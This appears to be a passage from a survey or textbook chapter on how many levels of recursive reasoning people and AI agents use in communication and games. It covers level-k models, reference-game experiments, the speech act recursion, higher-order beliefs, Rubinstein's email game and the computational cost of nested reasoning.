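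Learning this way can fail if she is learning too. After the mistake, she may switch to the agent's code just as it switches to hers, so they misunderstand each other again. A level-1 agent cannot foresee this, because the level-0 person in its model treats the agent as unchanging noise. A level-2 agent can consider that she may be adapting to it, but it may still guess wrong about whether she will switch. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi leave open whether, and under what conditions, such players reach an equilibrium.

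Gmytrasiewicz notes that equilibrium analysis can solve infinitely nested models in special cases. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen, a fixed point can be found because both parties already know the possible recipes, the human's level of rationality and that they share a reward. Schiffer required this kind of mutual knowledge of speakers and listeners, but Gmytrasiewicz cites an argument by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses that nobody can achieve it in practice. The best-response approach doesn't need mutual knowledge, but it needs a good set of models to start from. If the agent initially gives the opposite code zero probability, it will never learn that the informant is using that code, however many wrong objects it hands her.

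## How many levels people use

If an agent considers only informants at the wrong levels, watching for longer won't correct the error, so its designer needs some idea of how many levels people usually use when they reason about each other. Economists have measured this since the 1990s, mostly with games in which players try to outguess one another.

Level-k reasoning is a standard model of how many levels people use in games. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and, in most versions, chooses at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player gives the best response to level-1 players, and so on. Each player is one level above the players she imagines, as with the strategy levels of an interactive POMDP.

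### The guessing game

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked people in groups of 15 to 18 to each choose a number from 0 to 100. In four of the groups, the prize went to whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. A level-1 player assumes the others choose at random and average about 50, and so guesses 33.3. A level-2 player guesses two thirds of that, or 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. Repeating this step forever leads to zero, the game's only equilibrium.

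Nobody in these groups chose zero in the first round, and the average guess was 36.7. Almost half the guesses were close to 33.3 or 22.2, with few in between, and no more than a tenth were at level 3 or above. Three other groups aimed for half the average, and their guesses followed much the same pattern around 25 and 12.5.

Two thirds of the average guess, 36.7, is about 24.5. A level-2 guess was close to that target, and thinking further would not have helped, since a level-5 player would have guessed 6.6. The groups played four rounds and saw the results after each one. Their guesses fell from round to round, but Nagel found no sign that people were reasoning more deeply. The most common choice was still two steps below the previous round's average. She thinks players just adjusted their guesses in the direction that would have done better in the previous round.

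Level-k players have a strange view of other people, since each assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below her. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, propose a variant in which a player at step k responds to a mixture of all the lower steps. She knows their relative proportions but doesn't realise that anyone else thinks as far as she does. The share of players at each step follows a Poisson distribution:

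f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps. If τ is 1.5, about 22% of people choose at random, 33% take one step, 25% take two, and the remaining fifth take three or more. A step-2 player then expects two random players for every three at step 1, so she guesses 26.7 instead of 22.2. A step-3 player guesses 23.9. Further steps hardly change the guess because so few people think that far, so a player who already takes several steps gains almost nothing by taking another.

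The median estimate of τ across 24 datasets from guessing games was 1.61. Camerer and colleagues report that values between 1 and 2 explain the results of nearly 100 games of various kinds.

### What the bottom level does

All these estimates depend on what level 0 is assumed to do. A guess of 30 is roughly one step down from 50, but three steps down from 100, the highest number allowed, through 66.7 and 44.4 to 29.6.

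Nagel tested whether players start from 100 instead of 50. When the target is half the average, the guesses can't separate the two starting points, because starting at 100 adds one step to everyone's count. When the target is two thirds of the average, the guesses also cluster at numbers that a start at 100 does not predict. She ran three more groups with a target of four thirds of the average, where a player who starts at 100 can't guess any higher, and the guesses again clustered at other numbers. So 50 is the better starting point for this game, but that is little evidence of where people start in other games. Camerer and colleagues call uniformly random choice a "placeholder assumption".

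Communication has a more natural bottom level, since words have literal meanings and people have ordinary ways of doing a task, but the number of steps still depends on where the count starts. A pedagogic informant is two steps above a literal informant, because the literal agent she plans for is the first step, but only one step above a listener that takes words at face value. A designer therefore can't tell from an average of 1.5 steps in the guessing game whether a typical person will teach or just do the task.

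Another reason not to carry the number over directly is that an informant always has private information. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009) found that level-k models predicted behaviour well when players had the same information and a strong reason to coordinate, but much worse when players had private information.

### Listeners, one person at a time

Experiments on reference games come closer to an informant's task. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* points out that only about 17% of the trials in Frank and Goodman's 2012 experiment required pragmatic reasoning, so the experiment's high correlations do not by themselves show that listeners are pragmatic. Follow-up studies that concentrated on trials requiring pragmatic reasoning found little evidence of it.

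To see how individuals differ, Franke and Degen (2016, *Reasoning in Reference Games*) gave the same people many simple and complex trials. The blue square example is a simple trial when the word "circle" is unavailable, and "blue" should then make the listener favour the blue circle. When "circle" is available, the speaker has two words for each object. The trial is then complex, and "blue" should make the listener favour the blue square.

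The table gives the belief of three listeners in the intended object, with β at 1:

| Listener | What it assumes about the speaker | Simple trial | Complex trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing beyond the word being true | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L1 | She picks any true word at random | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| L2 | She prefers words that identify the object | 2/3 | 3/5 |

These labels again differ from the ones used here, where this L1 is still a literal agent because its speaker doesn't consider what anyone will infer. L1 solves the simple trial by noticing how many words the speaker had. L2 is the only pragmatic agent, and researchers can detect one only with the complex trial.

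*The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* gives the figures for one of Franke and Degen's experiments, in which 51 listeners each saw 66 trials, including 12 simple and 12 complex ones. They chose the intended object in 77% of the simple trials and 57% of the complex ones. Within each kind of trial, most people either split their choices evenly between the two candidates or chose the intended one at least three quarters of the time. They formed three groups, which match L0, L1 and L2. Franke and Degen found that a model with a mixture of these groups predicted the data better than one in which everyone reasons alike, especially for listeners.

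The average of 57% therefore comes from mixing people who draw the inference reliably with people who do not draw it at all, and does not describe a typical listener who is slightly pragmatic. An agent that fits one depth to everybody will be wrong about most of them.

Even a person's pattern of answers is only indirect evidence of how she reasoned. In *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, some participants explained that they had treated the message as a hint at the odd one out, so when they heard "red" they chose the only object that wasn't red. They never picked the intended object, but they weren't guessing, and a model based only on their choices would underestimate their reasoning. The title of an earlier study, *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning*, points to the opposite mistake of inferring good reasoning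 from correct choices.

### How many rounds did the speaker run?

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate depth from what speakers say. The standard speech act model explains a poor choice of words by a low β. The speaker has worked out which word is best but often fails to choose it. Jacob and colleagues instead suppose that she stopped reasoning early. Her inference budget is the number of rounds, n, that she completes before speaking, and it varies from one occasion to the next:

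P(u | t) = Σ_n P(n | group) · S_n(u | t)

Here t is what the speaker wants to refer to, S_0 is a literal speaker, and S_1 is a speaker who plans for a literal listener. The researchers never observe n. They divide the speakers into groups and find the distribution of n that makes each group's words most probable. Each round builds on the one before, so running the largest number of rounds also gives the results for every smaller number.

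They applied this to 948 games, with 46,994 rounds, in which one person described a colour so that another could pick it out from three. Speakers could write whatever they liked. Some called a purple patch "blue" because a more obviously purple patch was next to it. When the researchers grouped the rounds by difficulty, they found non-literal speakers only in the hardest condition, where the colours were most alike. When they grouped the pairs of players by how often they won, the weakest pairs had only literal speakers and the stronger pairs had a mixture of literal and non-literal ones. But a pair can also lose because of a poor listener, so the second result doesn't reflect only the speaker's skill.

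The budgets also did little to improve predictions. A literal listener model identified the intended colour 83.3% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a model with exactly one round of pragmatic reasoning. Accuracy was 84.0% with budgets estimated by skill and 82.7% with budgets estimated by difficulty. Jacob and colleagues explain that even the literal model has access to all three colours, which leaves little room for improvement. Still, these results are too close to show very precisely which assumption about depth is right.

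### Speakers with something to hide

The speakers so far have wanted the listener to succeed, but economists have also studied senders who would rather withhold some information. Suppose a seller's product has a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. She can prove its quality or stay silent, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality he expects. If he infers nothing from silence, he expects 2.5, so sellers with a 3 or a 4 show their proof. A buyer who anticipates this expects only 1.5 from a silent seller, so a seller with a 2 shows her proof too. After one more round of reasoning, the buyer infers that a silent seller has a 1.

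In laboratory versions of this game, the process usually stops partway. Some people with middling information stay silent along with those who have the worst, and limited depth of reasoning can explain this. However, at least one experiment with sellers and buyers found fairly high levels of reasoning.

Merging traffic is another case of partly opposed interests, since both drivers want to avoid a collision but each would like to go first. In *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021) inferred each driver's level together with what the drivers cared about. They trained their program on 30 recorded encounters and tested it on 15 others. It reproduced 93% of the decisions to yield or not, compared with 73% for a program that assumed the same level for everyone and 60% for one that assigned the roles of leader and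 follower in advance. The program that assumed a single level also inferred different goals, giving more weight to safety and comfort for both cars. The test set is small, but the comparison shows how a wrong assumption about drivers' levels can lead to wrong conclusions about their goals.

### Does a person have a fixed depth?

*Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) notes that the number of levels people use varies between individuals and with skill, and concludes that a shortcut or a fairly low level will probably best explain a human partner's behaviour. Camerer and colleagues mention evidence that people with more working memory are modestly better at ruling out bad strategies step by step.

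But a choice in the guessing game reflects both how far a player can reason and how far she expects the others to. Someone capable of ten steps should still guess 22 if she believes that everyone else will take one. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) cites an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates, a difference that the guessers' ability alone can't explain.

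The two-player version of the game helps to separate players' reasoning ability from their expectations of others. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so zero is the best choice whatever the other player does. But only 16 of the 72 students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's own experiment chose zero in at least one of two such games. Low expectations of their opponent cannot fully explain the choices of most of the others.

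Difficulty and time also matter. Speakers in the colour game appeared to reason about the listener only when the colours were hard to tell apart. Jacob and colleagues estimated how far chess players searched before moving, and found that stronger players searched further, as did players in slower games or against stronger opponents. This measures how many positions a player examines, not how many nested beliefs she considers. Strong players often face strong opponents, so some of the increase against stronger opponents may reflect the player's own strength. The number of levels may also change within a single encounter. Tian and colleagues assume that it stays constant, but they noticed that merging drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the higher level in the first moments.

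People may think further when it seems worth the effort. Camerer and colleagues suggest that future models could derive the distribution of thinking steps by weighing the benefits of further thinking against the effort it takes. If so, an agent should expect fewer steps from someone giving it a quick instruction than from the same person preparing a careful lesson.

### Following a story and working out a reply

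An average of one or two steps may seem too low, given how easily people follow stories about other people's thoughts. In Strawson's example of the leaking roof, the woman intends the man to think that she wants him to believe that the roof leaks. That sentence contains four nested mental states, but most people can understand it with some care.

Readers have an easier task than players, however, because the story states what each person believes and they only have to keep these beliefs in order. A player who has to respond at the same depth must work out what each imagined person would do, which means considering the options that person would reject as well as the one they would take. In the blue square example, a further level adds one more "thinks that" to the description, but calculating it requires another table of probabilities.

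People can also understand a deeper line of reasoning without acting on it. A player may see that repeated reasoning leads to a guess of zero and still guess 22, because she doubts that anyone else will reason that far. Asking her to explain the game would give a much higher estimate of her depth than watching her play. The estimate from her play is more useful to an agent that has to predict her behaviour.

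### When the other player is a machine

These experiments measure how people reason about other people. An informant teaching an AI agent may use fewer levels if she sees it as a simple machine, or more if she thinks it is very clever.

Barak and Costa-Gomes tested whether people change their strategy when their opponents are chatbots. In April 2024, 72 students played the three-player guessing game against two other students, and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess fell from 29 against students to 23 against the chatbots. Half the students guessed lower against the chatbots, but more than a third guessed higher. The share choosing zero rose from 4.2% to 15.3%.

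The two averages are about 1.3 and 1.9 steps, counting down from 50. Most of the difference comes from the students who chose zero, so it doesn't mean that everyone thought half a step further. Of the 11 who chose zero against the chatbots, six said the chatbots would be able to reason their way to it. Another four expected the chatbots to cooperate by choosing zero and sharing the prize, although all three players could have shared it by choosing any other number together.

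Every student played against people first, so practice may account for some of the change. In one of the four sessions, the relevant game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference in average guesses shrinks to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant, and the rise in zeros is only marginally significant (p = 0.066).

The students who expected the chatbots to reason perfectly were wrong. Barak and Costa-Gomes had asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 the question, and both answered 50. Any guess below 50 would have beaten them, so this mistake did not hurt the students. It could matter more in teaching, where someone who overestimates the agent may leave out a step she expects it to infer. Both chatbots are now old, and people who have used newer ones may have different expectations.

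Few other studies can be compared with this one. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists 15 studies from 2022 to 2026 that compare language models with people in strategic games. Only Barak and Costa-Gomes's is listed as testing how people change their play when they face the models. Barak and Costa-Gomes mention one earlier experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma against a language model, but defecting in that game gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does, so people's choices don't show how many levels they use.

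Teaching experiments come closer to an informant's situation, but they haven't measured how many levels people use either. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) asked people to teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. Under one rule, red cards go in the first bin, blue in the second, and green in either. A teacher tends to keep placing red and blue cards, because they seem most typical of the rule, and to neglect the cards that would eliminate other explanations. She may then overestimate what the learner knows.

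One version of the learner tracked what the teacher thought the learner knew. When her choices suggested that she was wrong about this, it told her what she seemed to be teaching and which alternative it still considered possible. The 30 participants chose more informative cards when teaching this learner than when teaching one that did not track their beliefs. People therefore adapt their teaching to what an AI agent reveals about its knowledge. But the learner assumed that its teacher was reasoning about a learner who didn't reason about her. Callaghan and colleagues varied which biases she might have but kept her level of reasoning fixed, so we can't tell from their results whether any of the teachers expected the learner to consider why they had chosen a particular card.

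## How many levels the agent needs

An agent that knows how many levels its informant reasons should reason exactly one level further. In the blue square example, an agent of depth 1 that hears "blue" gives the blue square a probability of 0.6, which is correct if the speaker plans for a literal listener. An agent of depth 2 gives it 0.636, which is too high for that speaker and correct only if the speaker plans for a pragmatic listener.

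If the designer can expect both parties to reach a fixed point, perhaps because they have worked together long enough to settle into a pattern, the agent instead needs enough levels to get close to that point. One round is enough in the tasks covered by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's theorem. In other tasks the number varies a great deal, even between problems as small as the blue square and the grass.

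### Two recursions, level by level

The table extends both recursions to more levels. It shows how strongly the agent, after hearing "blue", believes the word refers to the blue square, and how strongly, after seeing the informant on the pavement, it believes that grass is not allowed. The prior is how strongly it believed this before seeing her.

| Depth | "Blue", β = 1 | "Blue", β = 4 | Pavement, prior 0.5, β = 1 | Pavement, prior 0.1, β = 1 | Pavement, prior 0.1, β = 4 |
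|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.895 | 0.800 | 0.198 | 0.264 |
| 2 | 0.636 | 0.9998 | 0.857 | 0.200 | 0.329 |
| 3 | 0.652 | over 0.9999 | 0.889 | 0.200 | 0.397 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 1 |

With β at 1, each extra level roughly halves the distance between the belief in the blue square and its limit of 2/3, so three levels are plenty. The grass example with even odds converges much more slowly. The agent's doubt, meaning its remaining belief that grass is allowed, is 1/(2k + 3) at depth k, so it falls from 1/3 to 1/5 to 1/7. The agent needs 49 levels to become 99% sure that grass is not allowed, and no number of levels makes it certain. Wang and colleagues work out a similar sequence for the matrix used earlier for the squeaking toy, where the doubt after the learner's kth update is 1/(2k).

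A rough rule explains the difference. In both examples, the informant has an unambiguous option if the rival hypothesis is true: she can say "circle" or walk on the grass. Once the agent's doubt is small, another level changes it approximately like this:

new doubt ≈ r · (old doubt)^β

Here r is the prior odds of the rival hypothesis, divided by how often the informant would choose the observed act if the favoured hypothesis were true. For "blue", the prior odds are 1, and she says "blue" for the blue square only half the time, so r is 2. With β at 1, a small doubt would double at the next level, so the belief cannot approach certainty. Wang and colleagues' results give the exact limit. At the fixed point, the three objects share the four words equally, so each gets 4/3 of a word. The blue square gets 2/3 of "blue" and 2/3 of "square", and the blue circle gets all of "circle" and the remaining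 third of "blue".

For the pavement with even odds, r is exactly 1. The doubt shrinks only because of small terms that the rule leaves out, and these terms matter less as the doubt shrinks. Wang and colleagues note that convergence is slower whenever an entry of the matrix has to fall to zero, as the pavement entry does here for an informant who may walk on the grass.

If the agent starts out 90% sure that grass is allowed, r is 9. With β at 1, recursion can at most double the agent's belief in "not allowed". The literal agent already nearly doubles it, so deeper reasoning adds almost nothing.

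A larger β changes all of this, because raising a small doubt to the fourth power makes it tiny whatever r is. A larger β can therefore substitute for depth. With β at 2, an agent of depth 1 is already 71% sure of the blue square, which is more than an agent that assumes a β of 1 would be at any depth.

Depth matters most in the last column of the table, where the informant chooses carefully but the agent starts with the wrong idea. The agent's belief in the correct answer passes one half only at depth 5 and reaches 0.997 at depth 7. These extra levels would correct the agent's conclusion only if the informant reasoned nearly as deeply, and the experiments on human depth give little reason to expect that.

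### What the recursion optimises

It may seem obvious that informant and agent understand each other better the further they reason. Some researchers had conjectured this on the basis of simulations, but Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, show that it is false. They prove that each round of the speech act recursion increases, or at least never reduces, this quantity:

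G = H(words | meaning) + β · (expected utility)

H is the entropy of the speaker's choices, which measures how random they are once her meaning is fixed. The expected utility is the average of log L(s | u) − C(u), the value the speaker assigns to an utterance in the basic model. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret the entropy as saved effort, since choosing exactly the right word is harder than saying whatever comes to mind.

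When the listener updates, G can rise only through expected utility, because the entropy depends only on the speaker. When the speaker updates, she may accept lower expected utility for more randomness, so whether communication improves over a full round depends on β.

For example, suppose there are two patches of colour between blue and purple. "Blue" fits one of them twice as well as the other, and the reverse is true of "purple", but neither word is plainly false of either patch. A literal listener that hears the better word gives the intended patch odds of 2 to 1. Each further level of reasoning raises these odds to the power β. If β is 1, they stay at 2 to 1. If β is 1.2, they climb to 2.3, then 2.7, and at depth 10 the listener is about 99% sure. But if β is 0.9, they fall to 1.87, then 1.75, and at depth 10 the listener's belief in the right patch has dropped from 67% to 56%. This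 happens because the speaker chooses her words so carelessly that the listener discounts them, and a speaker who knows this has even less reason to choose them well, and so on.

Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that β = 1 is the turning point when there are as many words as meanings, all meanings are equally likely, words take no effort to use, and no word is completely false of any meaning. The best value of G comes from words that carry no information when β is below 1, and from giving each meaning its own word when β is above 1. If some words are plainly false of some meanings, as in the blue square example, communication usually can't break down completely. That example also has one more word than it has meanings, and starting from the literal listener, the belief tends to certainty only if β is above about 1.23.

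β determines where the recursion is heading, and depth determines how far along it the two parties get. Zaslavsky and colleagues reject the common view that the two trade off against each other. At depth 1 or 2, they are easy to confuse because a higher β and an extra level both make the listener more confident.

Depth and β are hard to separate in human data too. Zaslavsky and colleagues looked at an earlier reference game by Adam Vogel and colleagues, in which listeners needed several steps of reasoning to find the intended object. The model's fit improved over the first few levels and then got worse. With the standard speaker, the model fit best at depth 1 with β at 0.9, and its correlation with people's choices was 0.98. With a modified speaker, who also leans towards words she uses often, it fit best at depth 5 with β at 1.2, and the correlation was 0.97. The two models predict nearly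 the same listener behavior. To estimate people's depth from such data, a designer first has to choose a rule for how speakers pick their words, and a small change to that rule can move the estimate by four levels.

### When the task does some of the reasoning

An agent may also need fewer levels because the task rules out much of what the informant could mean. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (Stacy, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulates two players on a grid of coloured shapes. Only the signaler knows which item is the target. She can walk to it herself or name one of its features, such as "red", so that the receiver can go instead. Reaching the target earns both players 8 points, and every step loses them 1. If two items are red and one is right next to the signaler, the receiver can assume she means the other, since she would have walked to the near one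 herself.

Stacy and colleagues compared players who plan jointly in this way with an adapted speech act model. In the speech act model, the signaler considers walking costs when deciding whether to speak, but the receiver ignores them when working out what she means. The grid had six items and a wall near one of the players. With the wall near the receiver, the simplest pair of joint planners, whose receiver does no pragmatic reasoning, earned 77.7% of the best possible score, while the deepest speech act pair earned 50.0%. With the wall near the signaler, the figures were 64.0% and 44.5%. Further levels helped both kinds of player, but less than joint planning did.

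However, joint planning was not enough by itself. In another simulation with nine items, players who planned jointly without pragmatic reasoning earned 19% of the optimum, players with only pragmatic reasoning earned 4%, and players who combined the two earned 72%. Neither simulation involved people, but the result is still relevant to assistance games, where the human's reward already depends on who does what. An agent may gain more from working out which jobs the human would sensibly leave to it than from adding another level of recursive reasoning.

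### Listeners and speakers of different levels

The agents in these simulations had exact word meanings, but a trained system usually has only approximate ones. Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, trained neural networks to pick out one of several images from a message naming its colour, shape or both. They paired a literal listener and a pragmatic one with two speakers, one that planned for a literal listener and one that planned for a pragmatic listener. The second speaker used fewer words because it relied on the listener to infer the rest.

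With a listener trained to read messages literally, adding pragmatic reasoning afterwards made little difference:

| Speaker plans for | Literal listener | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|
| a literal listener | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| a pragmatic listener | 80.5% | 81.2% |

The extra level gained 0.7 percentage points with the terser speaker and almost nothing with the more explicit one. Both listeners did about 5 points better with the more explicit speaker. Naszádi and colleagues explain that the network had not learned the words perfectly, so it helped when the speaker mentioned both colour and shape.

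Reasoning about the speaker during training helped more. After learning from the explicit speaker, a listener that had reasoned this way during training scored 84.8%, compared with 80.7% for one that had not. After learning from the terser speaker, the scores were 83.2% and 79.1%. The first level of reasoning therefore adds about 4 points here if the agent uses it while learning what the words mean. The study did not include a listener one level above the terser speaker, so it doesn't show what the next level would add.

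De Weerd and colleagues have tested more levels, with computer players that learn from repeated games. Their zero-order player looks only for patterns in what the other does. A first-order player also puts itself in the other's position, a second-order player allows for the other doing the same, and so on. In de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, first- and second-order players clearly beat less sophisticated opponents in four competitive games, but a third order added comparatively little. This pattern appeared in rock–paper–scissors, in two versions of it with five moves, and in a bidding game played over several rounds, so it does not seem to be explained by the small number of moves in rock–paper–scissors, where three steps of outguessing lead back to the starting move. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de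 Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) reports similar diminishing returns above the second order for agents that trade with one another.

An informant and an agent with shared aims are closer to the players in de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij's *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*. The sender knows where both players' tokens should end up on a three-by-three grid, but he can tell the receiver only by moving his own token. Two zero-order players can easily misunderstand each other. Suppose the sender tries a new sequence of moves and the receiver goes to the wrong square. He concludes that the sequence sends her to that square, while she concludes that it means a different one.

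First- and second-order reasoning could help the players find a working code sooner, but how much it helped depended on which player used it, and in some cases they cooperated better at lower orders. Once they have a working code, both have a reason to keep using it, and de Weerd and colleagues doubt that reasoning about the other's mind adds to its stability. An agent may therefore need to reason about an informant's mind when they first meet, but hardly at all once they are used to each other.

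### When higher-order beliefs stop mattering

Simulations can only show what happened in particular games. Weinstein and Yildiz (2006), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, give a general condition under which the higher levels can safely be ignored. They count orders of belief. A first-order belief is about the facts, a second-order belief is about the other player's first-order belief, and so on. Their condition is that a change in what a player expects the others to do must always change her own best action by less, by a factor b below 1. If so, all beliefs above order k together can change what she does in equilibrium by at most

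b^k · D

where D is the largest difference between any two actions she might take in equilibrium.

This is because higher-order beliefs affect her only through what she expects the other player to do, and each step back towards her own decision multiplies the effect by b, making it smaller. In their example of two competing firms, each firm cuts its output by half a unit for every unit it expects the other to produce. The weights in a firm's decision are 1/2 for the first-order estimate of demand, 1/4 for the second-order estimate and 1/8 for the third, with alternating signs.

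The condition can also hold when the players share their aims. Suppose a person and a robot carry a table over a step that the person can see better. Each chooses how high to lift one end, within a range of 40 cm. Their shared penalty is the squared distance of each end from the ideal height, plus the squared difference between the heights of the two ends. The robot's best height is then halfway between its estimate of the ideal and the height it expects the person to choose, so b is ½. Five orders of belief fix the robot's choice to within 1.25 cm. If the squared difference between the ends counts nine times as much, b rises to 0.9, and the same precision takes 33 orders.

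How many levels the robot needs therefore depends on how much its best action follows from hers and how much from the facts. The game with the red and blue buttons is an extreme case, because all that matters is that both players use the same code. Weinstein and Yildiz's condition guarantees a single equilibrium if each player always has a unique best response, but the button game has several equilibria. Their *Finite-Order Implications of Any Equilibrium* examines what happens when a modeller fixes the lower orders of belief and lets the higher ones vary freely. If the players could be uncertain about enough different things, the possible outcomes include every one that survives the repeated elimination of actions that are never strictly best. Both button codes survive, so adding more orders of belief would not settle which one to use.

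In the example with two colour patches, each level multiplies the log odds by β, so β plays the role of b. If β is below 1, the literal meaning matters less with each level, but only because the words become less informative. If β is above 1, the words become clearer with each level, but the literal meaning determines which patch each word names, however many levels the agent uses. So an agent that talks with people can't correct a wrong literal meaning by adding levels.

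### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, describes a case in which the highest orders of knowledge matter however many lower ones are in place. The case can be adapted to a street market that takes place on half of all days. Ann finds out each morning whether it is on, but Bob doesn't. If both go on a market day, each gains 1. Anyone who goes alone, or when there is no market, loses 2, and anyone who stays at home gains and loses nothing. When the market is on, Ann's computer automatically emails Bob's. His computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost, which happens to one in a hundred.

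On an average market day, the computers send 100 messages. Ann and Bob then know that the market is on, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but rational players still never go.

If there is no market, Ann stays at home. If Bob gets no email, there is almost certainly no market, so he stays at home too. Suppose Ann's computer has sent the first email and received no reply. Either the email or the reply was lost, and the chance that it was the email is 50.25%. So Bob is probably at home, and since the loss from going alone is twice the gain from going together, Ann stays at home. If Bob's computer has replied and received nothing more, he reasons the same way about Ann and stays at home. The argument repeats for any number of messages. If the market were common knowledge, however, going together would be an equilibrium.

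*Faulty Communication* reports that the problem remains when messages have more realistic timing and when there are more than two players. But how the players learn about the market makes a difference. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate as long as messages fail rarely enough. Ann and Bob could not coordinate even after a hundred confirmations, but they can if the organiser of the market emails each of them separately. Each of them who gets the email is then 99% sure that the other did too, so going is worth 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97, provided that each expects the other to act on the email.

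Rubinstein's argument also depends on each player counting only her own losses, but players in an assistance game count each other's too. Suppose that Ann and Bob both lose 2 whenever just one of them goes. If Ann gets no answer, going has an expected value of about −0.51, but staying at home is now worse, at about −1.00, because Bob may have received her email and gone. So it is an equilibrium for Ann to go whenever the market is on and for Bob to go whenever he gets the first email. They earn 0.97 on an average market day and can ignore all the confirmations. Both staying at home is still an equilibrium, so each has to expect the other to play the better one.

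If the shared loss arises only when Ann goes alone, and a wasted trip by Bob carries no penalty, a different rule works. Bob goes as soon as he gets the first email, and Ann waits for one confirmation. A robot with this reward would need to send her only one reply, and she would gain nothing from a second. But if the designer penalizes the robot only for its own wasted trips, and Ann counts only hers, they are playing Rubinstein's game again.

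## What the recursion costs and how it is cut down

An extra level of reasoning can add almost no computation, or it can make a calculation hundreds of times longer. This depends mainly on whether the agent can store its results for one level and reuse them for the next.

### Storing the lower levels

The blue square example has three objects and four words, so each listener and speaker has a table of 12 numbers. The agent fills in L0's table, uses it to fill in S1's, and uses that to fill in L1's. Each extra level of depth adds one speaker and one listener, or 24 numbers, so an agent of depth 10 calculates 252 numbers. Even the 49 levels needed for 99% certainty in the grass example require fewer than 400, because each table has four entries.

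A program that stores no intermediate results gets the same answers much more slowly. To find one entry in L1's table, it has to work out how S1 would choose for each of the three objects. For each object it needs L0's belief after each of the four words, and for each word it checks which of the three objects the word fits. That makes 36 checks, and every further level multiplies the number by 12, so one entry at depth 10 takes about 186 billion checks.

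Storage helps only if the tables are small enough to fill in. In Ouyang and Frank's model of learning rules about strings of characters, the pedagogical learner had to run the model of the teacher repeatedly, and each of those runs had to run the literal learner repeatedly. Even a teacher who uses only digits can choose from a quadrillion ordered lessons of three five-character strings. Considering every possible rule would be a research problem in its own right, so Ouyang and Frank limited their learner to three candidate rules at a time and a list of lessons that people had written.

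### Sampling inside samples

When a table would be too large, a program can instead estimate an average from random samples (the Monte Carlo method). Suppose an agent uses 100 samples to estimate how the informant will choose. Each sample depends on how she expects a listener to respond, which takes another 100 samples to estimate. Each of those depends on what that listener expects of her, which takes 100 more, so the innermost step runs a million times.

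A million ordinary samples would give a very precise estimate, but a million nested ones do not. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) shows that if there are D layers of sampling inside the outermost one, the mean squared error shrinks in line with

1/N₀ + 1/N₁ + … + 1/N_D

where N₀ is the number of samples in the outermost layer and the others are the numbers drawn inside each sample of the layer above. For a fixed total of T innermost samples, this bound is tightest when every layer has the same number, and it then shrinks only as T^(−1/(D+1)). In the example it is proportional to 3/100, whereas a million samples without nesting would give one in a million. To halve the typical error, an ordinary estimate needs 4 times as many samples. An estimate with one inner layer needs 16 times as many, and one with two inner layers needs 64 times as many.

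*On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016) points out that the number of inner samples generally has to grow along with the number of outer samples, or the estimate will settle on a wrong value. Suppose an informant gives a second hint only if she thinks the agent will probably misunderstand the first. She puts the chance of being understood at 0.6, so she never gives one. An agent that estimates this chance from ten inner samples will find fewer than five successes about 17% of the time. It will therefore put the chance of a second hint at about 17%, whether it averages over a hundred such estimates or a million. With 100 inner samples, this falls to less than 2%.

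The informant in this example switches abruptly from one choice to the other at 0.5. If her choice instead changes smoothly with the estimate, as a softmax choice does, small errors above and below the true value largely cancel. For one inner layer, the bound then improves to 1/N₀ + 1/N₁², and halving the typical error takes 8 times as many samples instead of 16. Assuming that the informant is slightly random can therefore reduce the computation needed to model her, as well as make the model more realistic.

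### Planning over several turns

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that an agent using an interactive POMDP has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs at strategy level l if it considers at most M models at each level. A pragmatic agent needs strategy level 3, so with ten models per level it has to solve about 1,000. At depth 2 it needs level 5 and has to solve about 100,000. Using Gmytrasiewicz's listener, which simply adopts the beliefs stated in messages, saves one level and reduces the pragmatic agent's total to about 100.

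If all ten models at one level included the same ten models below them, the agent could solve each model once and store the result, for a total of 30 solutions. But each model includes its own beliefs about the models below it, and these beliefs change with every observation, so the agent can usually reuse much less.

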